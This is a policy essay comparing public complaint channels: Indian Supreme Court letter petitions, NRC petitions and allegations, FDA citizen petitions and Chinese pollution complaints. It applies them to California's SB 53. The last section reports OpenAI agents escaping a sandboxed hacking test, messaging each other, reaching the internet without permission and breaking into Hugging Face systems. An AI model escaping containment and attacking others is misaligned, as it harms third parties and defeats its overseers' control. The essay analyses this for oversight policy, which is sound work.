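Suppose a woman writes that her son died after police officers beat him in a cell. Her letter fits the fifth category, so the PIL Cell can pass it on. The staff may first ask the authority concerned for a report, according to the Court's handbook, which the Deccan Herald quotes. The file then goes to a judge the Chief Justice has nominated for this work. If the judge approves, the registry gives the letter a case number and lists it for a hearing. The bench can then appoint an amicus curiae or a commissioner, as the Court did for Batra and the quarry workers. The staff need a registrar's approval to reject the letter.

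The authority's report is a sensible check, and it would probably have caught the mistake about the two prisoners in Bihar. But it also endangers the letter writer, because the police force she accuses may learn of her complaint and give its own account before any judge has read hers. A suit under the US False Claims Act, by contrast, stays sealed while the government investigates.

Changes in 1993 and 2003 made the rules stricter. Prisoners asking for early release or parole must now go through the High Courts, the top courts of the states, although the Supreme Court may still hear serious allegations of torture directly. Staff may forward, without comment, any letter that a High Court or another authority could handle. The Chief Justice also suggested asking for a sworn statement where that would not be "too onerous", which is close to what Pathak had wanted twenty years earlier.

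A letter about AI could fall under the clause on "other matters of public importance". The PIL Cell would then pass it on to the judge, who would still have to decide that a fundamental right was at stake.

### How many letters become cases

The Supreme Court of India treats very few of the letters it receives as petitions. The Deccan Herald reported five years of figures that the Court's registry disclosed in reply to a Right to Information Act request. *Indian Judiciary* (2024), published by the Court, gives its yearly counts.

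| Year | Letters, registry's reply | Letters, annual report | Letters that became cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20,821 | 24,666 | 3 |
| 2009 | 20,904 | 21,180 | 1 |
| 2010 | 24,611 | 24,611 | 1 |
| 2011 | 35,026 | 35,026 | 0 |
| 2012 | 41,314 | 41,314 | 0 |
| 2021 | not given | 111,830 | not given |
| 2022 | not given | 115,120 | not given |
| 2023 | not given | 73,216 | not given |
| 2024, to August | not given | 34,212 | not given |

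By the registry's count, five of 142,676 letters became cases, or about one in 28,500. The two sources give different numbers of letters for 2008 and 2009, but using the larger figures would lower that rate only slightly. The SEC gives roughly one award for every 270 tips, even though an award requires much more than opening a case.

Other published totals look inconsistent because they count different things. The Supreme Court Observer's *Political interests, personal agendas, bland orders* (2023) gives 113,904 PILs for 2021, which is the number of letters in the annual report plus the 2,074 formal writ petitions listed beside them. Letters made up 99 percent of the Observer's total of 923,277 for 1985 to 2019, so a claim that Indians file 100,000 public interest cases a year is based mostly on letters. A news agency story carried by LatestLY (2021) gives a far smaller government figure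 of 1,176 for 2019, when more than 70,000 letters arrived. That figure comes from the Court's case management system and probably covers only matters that the registry had entered as cases. Gera (2022), in *14 of 25 HCs registered a decline in pending PILs in 2021*, reports 2,871 PILs pending in August 2021, which is a backlog and not a yearly intake.

For recent years the annual report provides only indirect evidence. It marks the petitions that the Court registered *suo motu*, or on its own initiative, which judges may do after reading a letter or a news story. Between 2013 and August 2024 the Court registered 44 of these petitions and received about 775,000 letters. If all 44 had started with a letter, about one letter in 18,000 would have succeeded. This estimate is rough because the numbers of successful letters and *suo motu* petitions don't match exactly. In 2008 the registry counted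 three successful letters, but the annual report shows only two *suo motu* petitions.

Many of the other letters were probably honest requests for help with private disputes that the guidelines exclude. Staff may have sent others to a High Court, or prompted an official to fix the problem by asking him for a report. The annual table doesn't show how often this happened, or how many letters described something as bad as the quarries and went no further. In 2022 the Court received more than three times as many letters as cases of all kinds, so the staff can't have had long to spend on each one.

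People with lawyers had much better access. Five letters succeeded in five years, and the annual report lists 824 public interest writ petitions for the same period.

### Who chooses the causes

In most lawsuits the person who sues decides what the case is about, but in a letter case the judges have most of that control. They pick the letter, the lawyer who argues it and the commissioner who investigates it, and they can widen the case to cover people who never complained. The legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania argues in *Courting the People* (2017) that this looseness was a defect of public interest litigation (PIL) from the beginning, not just something later judges abused. His main examples come from Delhi, where courts in PIL cases ordered slums demolished without hearing the residents.

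Pathak had seen the danger in 1983, when he wrote that these cases shape the lives of many people who may have had no voice in them, and that members of one group may want different things. He wanted the Court to notify everyone an order might affect. The Court handled the quarry case better than the cases Bhuwania describes, since its commissioners interviewed the workers and asked whether they wanted to leave. If it had closed the quarry because of the dust without asking them, it could have left them with no income.

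Under the 1988 rules, letter writers can no longer pick a sympathetic judge, because the Chief Justice nominates one. This prevents the favoritism that worried Pathak, but it gives one judge great influence over which letters succeed. A Chief Justice who disliked a subject could keep out letters about it without announcing a change of policy.

In *Public Interest Litigation in India* (2009), Varun Gauri, then an economist at the World Bank, found that claimants from advantaged groups had become significantly more likely to win fundamental rights claims than claimants from marginalized groups, reversing the pattern of the 1980s. This is a serious finding because the Court created the procedure for the poor. It doesn't prove that judges turned against them, since richer claimants may have brought stronger cases or hired better lawyers. It also doesn't show who benefited, because a well-off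 petitioner can win cleaner air for a whole city. By the time the pattern reversed, hardly any letters became cases, so his results are better evidence about formal petitions than about letters.

Formal petitions have also attracted people who file again and again. In December 2025 the Supreme Court Observer profiled Manohar Lal Sharma, a serial petitioner in public interest litigation (PIL) who had just died, and in 2023 it described PIL as an extension of "political theatre". The Court tried to deal with such cases in 2010. *State of Uttaranchal Vs. Balwant Singh Chaufal & Ors* (Bhandari, 2010) told judges to check a petitioner's credentials, make sure that the claims appear correct and the public interest is substantial, and impose heavy costs on people with improper motives. It also told every High Court to write its own rules. In June 2022 two Supreme Court judges again criticized frivolous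 petitions.

These rules suit petitions from lawyers and activists better than they suit letters. The threat of costs means little to someone who has no money. A check on credentials would also favor a well-known organization over a man on death row like Batra, who was better placed than any organization to know what the warder had done. The Court was already accepting almost no letters by 2009, so it is hard to tell whether the 2010 rules kept any out.

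### What the successful letters found

The best argument for letter petitions is that a few brought the Court evidence it probably would not have received otherwise. The prisoner Batra wrote about was in the custody of the man who had attacked him. The quarry workers couldn't leave, and two years later the state that should have protected them was telling Parliament that they did not exist. Another prisoner, Rama Murthy, wrote to the Chief Justice from the central jail in Bangalore, and the Court used his letter to examine conditions in jails. A reward would have been useless in these cases because nobody was going to recover any money.

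The Morcha, a campaign group, had already found the bonded laborers in Faridabad before it wrote to anyone. Its letter led to a first report five days later, which turned the group's claim into an official finding that Haryana had to answer. Later investigations found many more people than the 55 in the letter.

A mistake would also have done fairly little harm at the start. If the two lawyers had found well-paid workers with clean water, the Court would have lost a weekend of their time. The judges did worry about such cases, and an order published by Legitquest lists questions the Court asked itself about letters, including what to do when a letter contains too few facts to act on and when an investigation shows that the complaint was baseless. Sending someone to look is a reasonable response to a letter with too few facts, but no court could do it for 115,000 letters a year.

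The court's practice of appointing commissioners may be a more useful model for AI than its acceptance of letters. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a test for biological weapons risks can rarely prove it alone, especially after losing her job and access to the company's systems. A court or agency could send someone to check. Two lawyers could see dust and leaking huts, but this investigator would have to understand test records, which is one reason to send such petitions to an expert agency instead of a court. The investigator would also have to arrive before anyone could delete the records. Pathak thought a court should normally warn the other side before appointing a commissioner, but he made an exception for when evidence might disappear.

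## Petitions and complaints to regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and factories

A specialist regulator already employs people who can judge a technical complaint, whereas India's Supreme Court had to bring in an outside expert to find out how to make the Faridabad quarries safer. Some regulators must also answer the people who complain. Since 1975, anyone has been able to ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, to act against a license holder. Under rule 2.206 of its regulations, the NRC must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why it won't.

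### How a nuclear petition works

The NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019) requires a petition to be in writing, ask for some kind of enforcement action, and give supporting facts. Petitioners don't need a lawyer or a personal stake in the matter. They don't have to mention the rule, because staff can treat an ordinary letter as a petition. They also don't have to allege a violation. A specific technical deficiency may be enough, because the NRC can issue an order over a potentially hazardous condition.

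Suppose a retired engineer reads in a public inspection report that a reactor's backup pump has failed twice. She writes to the NRC and asks it to shut the plant until the operator replaces the pump. An NRC petition manager first checks whether the danger might require immediate action, which the head of the responsible office can approve. The manager also warns her that her name and petition will become public, then sends the operator a copy of the petition.

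A petition review board then decides whether to accept the petition. Its chair is usually a senior manager, and its members include technical staff, an enforcement specialist and, if necessary, a lawyer. The board should meet within three weeks of the petition reaching the office. It accepts the petition if the facts justify further inquiry and the NRC hasn't already resolved the issue. If the staff reviewed the pump last year, the engineer must provide significant new information or explain why that review doesn't settle her complaint. She can put her case to the board in a public meeting or a transcribed call.

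If the board accepts the petition, the head of the office grants it fully or partly, or denies it, and gives reasons. The NRC aims to acknowledge or close a petition within 90 days, propose a decision within another 120, and issue a final one within 45 days after the petitioner and operator have commented. These periods add up to more than eight months. The NRC's commissioners can review the decision on their own initiative within 25 days, but they won't consider requests for a review.

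NRC staff reject general opposition to nuclear power, unsupported claims, letters from mass-mailing campaigns, and petitions from people who want to remain anonymous. They send allegations of deliberate wrongdoing to a separate confidential program. These rules probably help keep the number of petitions low enough for the NRC to answer each one.

### How often the NRC grants petitions

Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted 412 petitions since 1975, or roughly ten a year:

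| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but NRC staff acted on the subject | 51 | 12% |
| Denied | 266 | 65% |

Ellen Ginsberg was then the general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. She argued that the NRC's record shouldn't be judged by how often it takes the most extreme step, an order against a plant. That is reasonable, since an inspection or a repair may solve the problem without an order. But she said that petitions often repeat concerns the NRC has already found. If she was right, the petitions revealed fewer new problems than the 35 percent rate of NRC action suggests.

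David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, spoke to the commissioners on the same day. He said in *Potential Changes to the 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (Lochbaum, 2018) that the NRC had never granted one of his group's petitions, but that the petitions had helped to resolve numerous safety problems. A petition can help without being granted, because an operator may fix a fault while the petition is pending, or staff may act on a concern without doing what the petitioner asked. Lochbaum also said that formal responses to petitions were generally much better than the NRC's replies to his group's letters. This is one user's opinion, but he had tried both, and it suggests that the duty to answer makes officials take more care.

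The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the NRC had issued no orders in response to any of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Staff told the auditors that the tests for rejecting petitions were subjective. One test let them reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way, but nobody had clearly defined the term. The NRC had promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no evidence that it had done so.

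Some petitioners complained that the employees who judged their petitions had also made the decisions the petitions challenged. This seems a serious weakness even if the employees are honest. An engineer who approved a pump last year has a motive to think new evidence against it is weak. Having someone from another office chair the review would help, though that person would know less about the plant.

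In 2019 the NRC clarified its tests and assigned an employee to make sure the assessments take place. An expert team that examined concerns about gas pipelines at Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, later recommended further changes. The NRC's *Differing View* records that some of the agency's specialists, including its petition coordinator, thought these changes were unnecessary so soon after the 2019 revision.

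### Why courts rarely review a refusal

A petitioner who loses can go to court, but she is unlikely to succeed. Joette Lorion wrote to the NRC about the Turkey Point nuclear plant near her home in Miami. The NRC treated her letter as a 2.206 petition and refused to suspend the plant's license. In *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court held that challenges to such refusals go directly to a federal appeals court, but it left open whether judges could review the refusal at all.

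On the same day, the Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney*, the lethal injection case, and presumed that courts can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. Appeals courts have since applied that presumption to the NRC. After the September 11 attacks, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to order stronger security at Indian Point and to shut the plant down in the meantime. In *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York held that it could not review the NRC's refusal. Congress had told the NRC to protect public safety but had not said when it must act against a particular plant, so the judges had no legal standard to apply.

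*Heckler* left room for courts to review an agency's refusal to act if the agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal responsibilities. Courts seldom find that an agency has done this. A single refusal isn't enough to prove it, and an agency that answers each petition with reasons can easily show that it is still doing its job.

Petitioners have a better chance in court if they ask for a general rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and found that its reasons had no basis in the statute. The Court distinguished refusing to make a rule from refusing to enforce one, because agencies refuse to make rules less often and must explain those refusals publicly. A group worried about AI might therefore do better asking an agency to require safety tests from every developer than asking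 it to investigate one. The group would still need standing to sue, and a rule can take years to make.

Judges can also help when an agency doesn't answer a petition. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can compel a specific action that the law requires, but can't tell the agency how to use its discretion. If the NRC left the engineer's petition unanswered for five years, a court could order it to decide, but the NRC could still deny the petition.

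### Confidential reports about nuclear plants

The NRC gets far more information through its allegations program, which handles claims of wrongdoing or unsafe practice confidentially and pays no rewards. It received 261 allegations in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, about 27 times the average yearly number of petitions. Nearly all came from employees of license holders or their contractors, private citizens, anonymous people, NRC staff or the license holders themselves. License holders supplied 48 percent of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing, typically after starting their own investigations.

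One allegation can contain several concerns, which the NRC investigates separately. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. The 2024 figures were lower, at 18 and 39 percent, but some cases were still open.

The 22 percent for reactors measures something different from the 23 percent of petitions that the NRC granted. The NRC can substantiate a concern about a missing inspection record without punishing anyone. It can also deny a petition that correctly identifies a fault if it thinks shutting the plant would be excessive.

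These rates still suggest that the program attracts fairly good information. If 22 percent of reports are true, about 82 percent of those that passed the hypothetical screen described earlier would be true. The quality is probably this high because many of the people who contact the NRC work at the plants they complain about.

The program does less for workers who say their employers punished them for speaking up. These discrimination claims were the largest category in 2024, but only 41 percent of those about reactors contained enough facts to justify an investigation. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 claims, though it had closed only about a quarter of those worth investigating. In 83 percent of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn the complaint. Some of these workers may have settled or found other jobs, but others may have given up.

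The NRC also looks for patterns in the number of allegations from each plant. In 2024 the median was three per operating site. A site with two reactors gets a closer review if workers and anonymous sources send more than three times the median, which in 2024 meant more than nine. Saint Lucie, in Florida, rose from four allegations to 20, and Quad Cities, in Illinois, from three to 11.

At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed 12 people from departments such as engineering and maintenance, who said they felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors, and found that senior managers' behavior had made most operators unwilling to report nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. The NRC would have missed this problem if it had interviewed only the first 12 people. Many of the allegations had concerned operations, and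 several arrived before the inspection, so they may well have led the NRC to look there.

At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found an adequate environment for raising concerns. A jump in reports can therefore be a false alarm, or a sign that workers trust the regulator. In Michigan, allegations about the Palisades plant rose from three in 2024 to eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The NRC inspected the plant that summer and found that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were hesitant to raise safety concerns. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) attributes the inspection to routine oversight and "other avenues", which may include the allegations.

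An AI regulator could make similar comparisons if it received enough reports. If three engineers each complained about a different skipped test, each complaint might be weak individually, but together they would justify a visit. The regulator would have to allow for the size of the company, as the NRC does, and for the possibility that a company has few reports because it has frightened its staff into silence.

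Confidentiality makes the NRC's work harder to check. If the agency has already reviewed an issue as an allegation, it won't accept a public petition on the same issue. Staff will tell the petitioner what they concluded, without mentioning the allegation. That protects the worker who reported it, but a mistaken conclusion may go unchallenged.

### Drug companies that petition against competitors

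Workers and campaigners send many of the complaints about nuclear plants, but at the FDA, companies have learned to use petitions against their competitors. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action, and the agency's rules require a response within 180 days, though the response can be provisional. A patients' group might ask for a warning label. A company that sells a brand-name drug can ask the FDA not to approve a cheaper generic copy until the generic's maker has done more tests.

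Such a request can be sensible. A generic must be bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent as the original, and the company that developed the drug may know better than anyone how a copy could fail. But the company also gains if the FDA is merely slow to answer, because it keeps the market to itself in the meantime.

Even a short delay can be very profitable. Suppose a company will lose $2 million of profit a day once a generic goes on sale, and a petition costs $200,000 in legal and scientific fees. A ten-day delay is worth $20 million, so the petition breaks even if it has a 1 percent chance of causing one, and the company could rationally file it while expecting regulators to reject it.

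Congress responded in 2007 with section 505(q) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forbids the FDA to delay approving a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must also take final action on such a petition within 150 days, reduced from 180 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the problem and disclose who is paying them. The FDA may reject a petition if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue. Brennan (2016), in *FDA Declines PhRMA Changes, Offers Final Rule on Citizen Petitions*, reports that the agency adopted detailed rules for the law only in 2016.

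The best-known evidence on these petitions is Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions*, which found that brand-name companies filed the vast majority of those submitted between 2011 and 2015. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier 2018) reports that the FDA denied 92 percent of them, and 98 percent of those filed within six months of the end of a patent or similar exclusive right. An earlier study of petitions from drug companies' competitors, covering 2001 to 2010, put the denial rate at 81 percent.

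The timing is more suspicious than the denial rate. A scientific concern about a generic could arise at any time, and a company that filed just before losing its monopoly had an obvious motive. But the 92 percent denial rate probably overstates how many petitions were frivolous. The FDA sometimes denies a petition because it has to answer before it has finished reviewing the generic, and it doesn't want to settle the scientific question early. The other 8 percent may include some petitions that identified real problems, or that requested things the FDA was about to do anyway.

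Carrier thinks the law has not worked. The FDA is more optimistic. In its report for fiscal 2022, it describes a general decline in these petitions over the previous few years, despite a rise that year, and suggests that its 2019 guidance on spotting petitions meant to cause delay may have helped. Fewer petitions wouldn't necessarily mean less obstruction. Feldman (2020) describes petition abuse as one of many tactics drug companies use to protect their revenue, so some may have switched to another.

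Punishing abuse is difficult. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the maker of the antibiotic Vancocin in 2017, alleging that it had made 43 submissions to the FDA to delay generic versions. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the conduct had stopped years earlier and the Commission hadn't shown it was about to resume.

The 150-day deadline also gives the most commercially motivated petitions priority for FDA scientists' time. The agency must give a drug company's petition against a generic a final answer within that period, but it can answer a patients' group provisionally and then take years to decide.

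If an AI developer had to hold back a model until a regulator had answered every petition about it, competitors would have a good reason to file one the week before the release. Regulators should still accept petitions from competitors, whose engineers may recognize a dangerous shortcut sooner than anyone else outside the company. A regulator could require competitors to disclose who paid for a petition, and let the release go ahead on schedule unless its own staff found a serious danger. Nuclear petitions work in much the same way, because the plant keeps running unless an NRC official decides it should stop.

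### Public and private complaints about Chinese factories

The effect of a complaint by itself is hard to judge from the nuclear and drug petitions, because a dangerous plant attracts more inspections as well as more complaints. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* by running an experiment across China.

Many of China's largest industrial polluters have automatic monitors that send emissions readings to the government, which publishes them. The researchers randomly assigned firms to groups that would receive different kinds of complaint or none. When a firm in the public group broke its pollution limit, volunteers posted a complaint to the local regulator on Weibo, a social media site. Volunteers complained about firms in the private groups through channels that other people couldn't see. The control firms received no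 complaints from the experiment. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the complaints.

Public complaints to regulators reduced the firms' violations by about 62 percent. They also reduced the average concentration of pollutants in what the firms released, by about 12 percent for air pollution and 4 percent for water pollution. Private complaints had much less effect. Those sent directly to regulators produced only marginal declines, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

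The researchers also added likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which made them more visible without changing the evidence in them. This raised the likelihood of a written reply by 40 percent and of an on-site investigation by 65 percent. For example, a regulator that would otherwise have visited 20 of every 100 firms named in posts would visit 33.

Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from promoting economic growth to avoiding unrest over pollution. An official could ignore a private message at little risk, but if he ignored a popular post, he might have to explain himself to superiors who worry about public anger. The complaints added little to what the regulator could already see about violations in the monitoring data, so they seem to have worked by making officials more willing to act.

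The researchers checked whether regulators neglected other polluters to deal with the ones people complained about. They randomly varied the share of firms that received complaints in each prefecture, a unit of local government. Pollution at the control firms didn't rise enough to offset the improvement at the firms that received complaints.

There are good reasons not to expect the same effect everywhere. The volunteers complained about violations that a monitor had recorded, so their claims were much more reliable than the average online complaint. The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement*, a policy brief on the experiment, stresses that the volunteers used officially sanctioned channels. A regulator in another country might care less about unrest, or might already answer private complaints properly. Companies can also buy likes and shares,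 so a regulator that followed online attention too closely could end up investigating the firms whose rivals tried hardest to draw attention to them.

The experiment is most relevant to AI dangers that outsiders can see. If a developer publishes a safety policy and then releases a model without the promised test report, anyone can point that out, and a popular post may get a faster reaction than an email. But an engineer who knows that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen shouldn't describe the details on social media. Public channels for reporting AI incidents, such as California's, have to handle both kinds of information.

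### What a duty to answer adds

The Chinese regulators' replies suggest a way to get some of the benefit of publicity without publishing everything. A regulator could announce that it had received a serious complaint, name the official handling it, and set a date for an answer. If the reasons for its answer contained dangerous information, it could publish a short version and give the full one to an inspector general or a legislative committee. The public could at least see whether the regulator had missed its date, and someone with access to the evidence could check the reasons.

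Written reasons are useful even if no court will review them. They force an official to take a position on the evidence, and a successor, journalist or legislator can later compare that position with what happened, which is impossible if staff just delete a tip. If the NRC told the retired engineer that the pump was safe and it then failed, there would be a record of who had decided and why.

Answering every report properly takes too much staff time for agencies that receive tens of thousands of them. Some NRC staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. At that rate, ten petitions a year would take 1,500 hours, less than one employee's working year, but the SEC would need around 2,000 people to answer its roughly 27,000 tips from fiscal 2025. The Supreme Court of India, which has received over 100,000 letters in some years,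 would need many more. A legislature could reserve the full procedure for complaints that give specific facts and ask for a specific action, and require only a brief reply to the rest.

The regulator still decides whether to investigate, how thoroughly, and what to do about the result. A refusal with written reasons satisfies rule 2.206. If legislators want an investigation, they have to require one, as Congress did for complaints about union elections. They should probably also put the duty to answer in a statute, because rule 2.206 is the NRC's own regulation and the agency can rewrite it. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman that the agency's current overhaul covered 47 regulations, and asked for a list of everything it had changed or removed.

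## California's AI safety law and the investigation of OpenAI

California put its reporting rules for frontier AI developers in a statute, where an agency can't rewrite them, but it included no duty to answer members of the public who complain. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect in January 2026. An outside group has since accused OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of breaking it with several model releases. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over something else, a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out against another firm. (An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.)

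### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and follow it. These risks include models that help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks by themselves, or escape their developer's control. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if the developer breaks its framework, makes false or misleading statements about these risks, or fails to report a serious incident. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly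 revenue, so bad publicity may deter more than the fine.

The developer writes the framework, and SB 53 sets no limits of its own on what a model may do, whereas a regulator chooses the limits in a factory's discharge permit. A cautious company could therefore expose itself to more penalties than a careless one by promising more.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

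Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, and the office's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. For now, outsiders can't tell how many members of the public have filed reports or how many of those reports were baseless.

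Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Proposition 65 lets private parties sue, but a group that finds a violation of SB 53 can only publish its evidence, send it to the state and wait for the state to act. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it pays them no reward.

### The first Midas Project complaint

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model named GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. At that level, the policy requires special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim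 it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

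The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

The complaint had a serious basis, but public evidence could not settle it. Anyone can argue about what the policy meant, and it counts against OpenAI that the company explained its narrower reading in the safety report for the model that depended on it. But whether the model had long-range autonomy is a question of fact, and answering it would take the full test results, which the state could subpoena and the Midas Project could not.

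The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an interview that he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The timing isn't evidence that the Midas Project influenced him, since his office was already investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images of real people that its chatbot had generated without their consent. The office had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January.

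### The second complaint

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also committed to assign the model a tier from one to three in each category and take precautions to match.

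Forlini (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the Midas Project had compared that promise with OpenAI's later releases and found no tiers for any of them. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no category for loss of control. OpenAI's public response therefore doesn't address that part of the complaint.

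The September complaint is stronger than the February one because checking it takes little expertise. A reader can look up the promise in one document and search for the tiers in three others, much as a river group compares a factory's published discharges with its permit. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers but kept them private, in which case the dispute would be about whether the framework promised to publish them. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each release's four missing tiers separately.

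Bonta's office has not announced a case based on either complaint. It served a subpoena on OpenAI 16 days after Forlini's article appeared, but its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), tied the subpoena to an investigation that began with a cyberattack in July.

### How OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and was running them in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16.

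Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. California Attorney General Bonta's office opened the state's lawsuit in November with its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI gave itself more credit in its technical report. By its account, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's network, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack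 and had seen traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

In this version, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim's disclosure and learned from its own alarm that its agents were misbehaving, and the victim's evidence helped connect the two. OpenAI might have made the connection alone, but probably more slowly. Either way, it found out roughly a week after the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that by then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

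Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs as early as late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders had little chance of raising the alarm in May or June because nearly all the evidence was inside the company.

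### Why SB 53 may not have covered the attack

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the escape. According to the article, SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

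KQED's reading may be right, but it leaves out one kind of incident. Kodama and Chen's guide, written six months before the attack, also lists a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, which counts even if nobody is hurt. The exception for tests applies only to those designed to bring out deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Some of the earlier misbehavior also happened during ordinary training. But the deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a company could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test don't meet that standard.

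The answer matters mainly for the warning signs, since OpenAI announced the attack itself well within 15 days of making the connection. If what the team saw in late May had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by about June 10, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services might not have understood the report or acted on it, but it would have had a reason to ask questions.

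OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework may not have helped either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, reads the Frontier Governance Framework as applying mostly to models that OpenAI releases. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers internal models, but the company wrote the newer one specifically to satisfy SB 53 and European rules.

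### The outside inquiry that OpenAI invited

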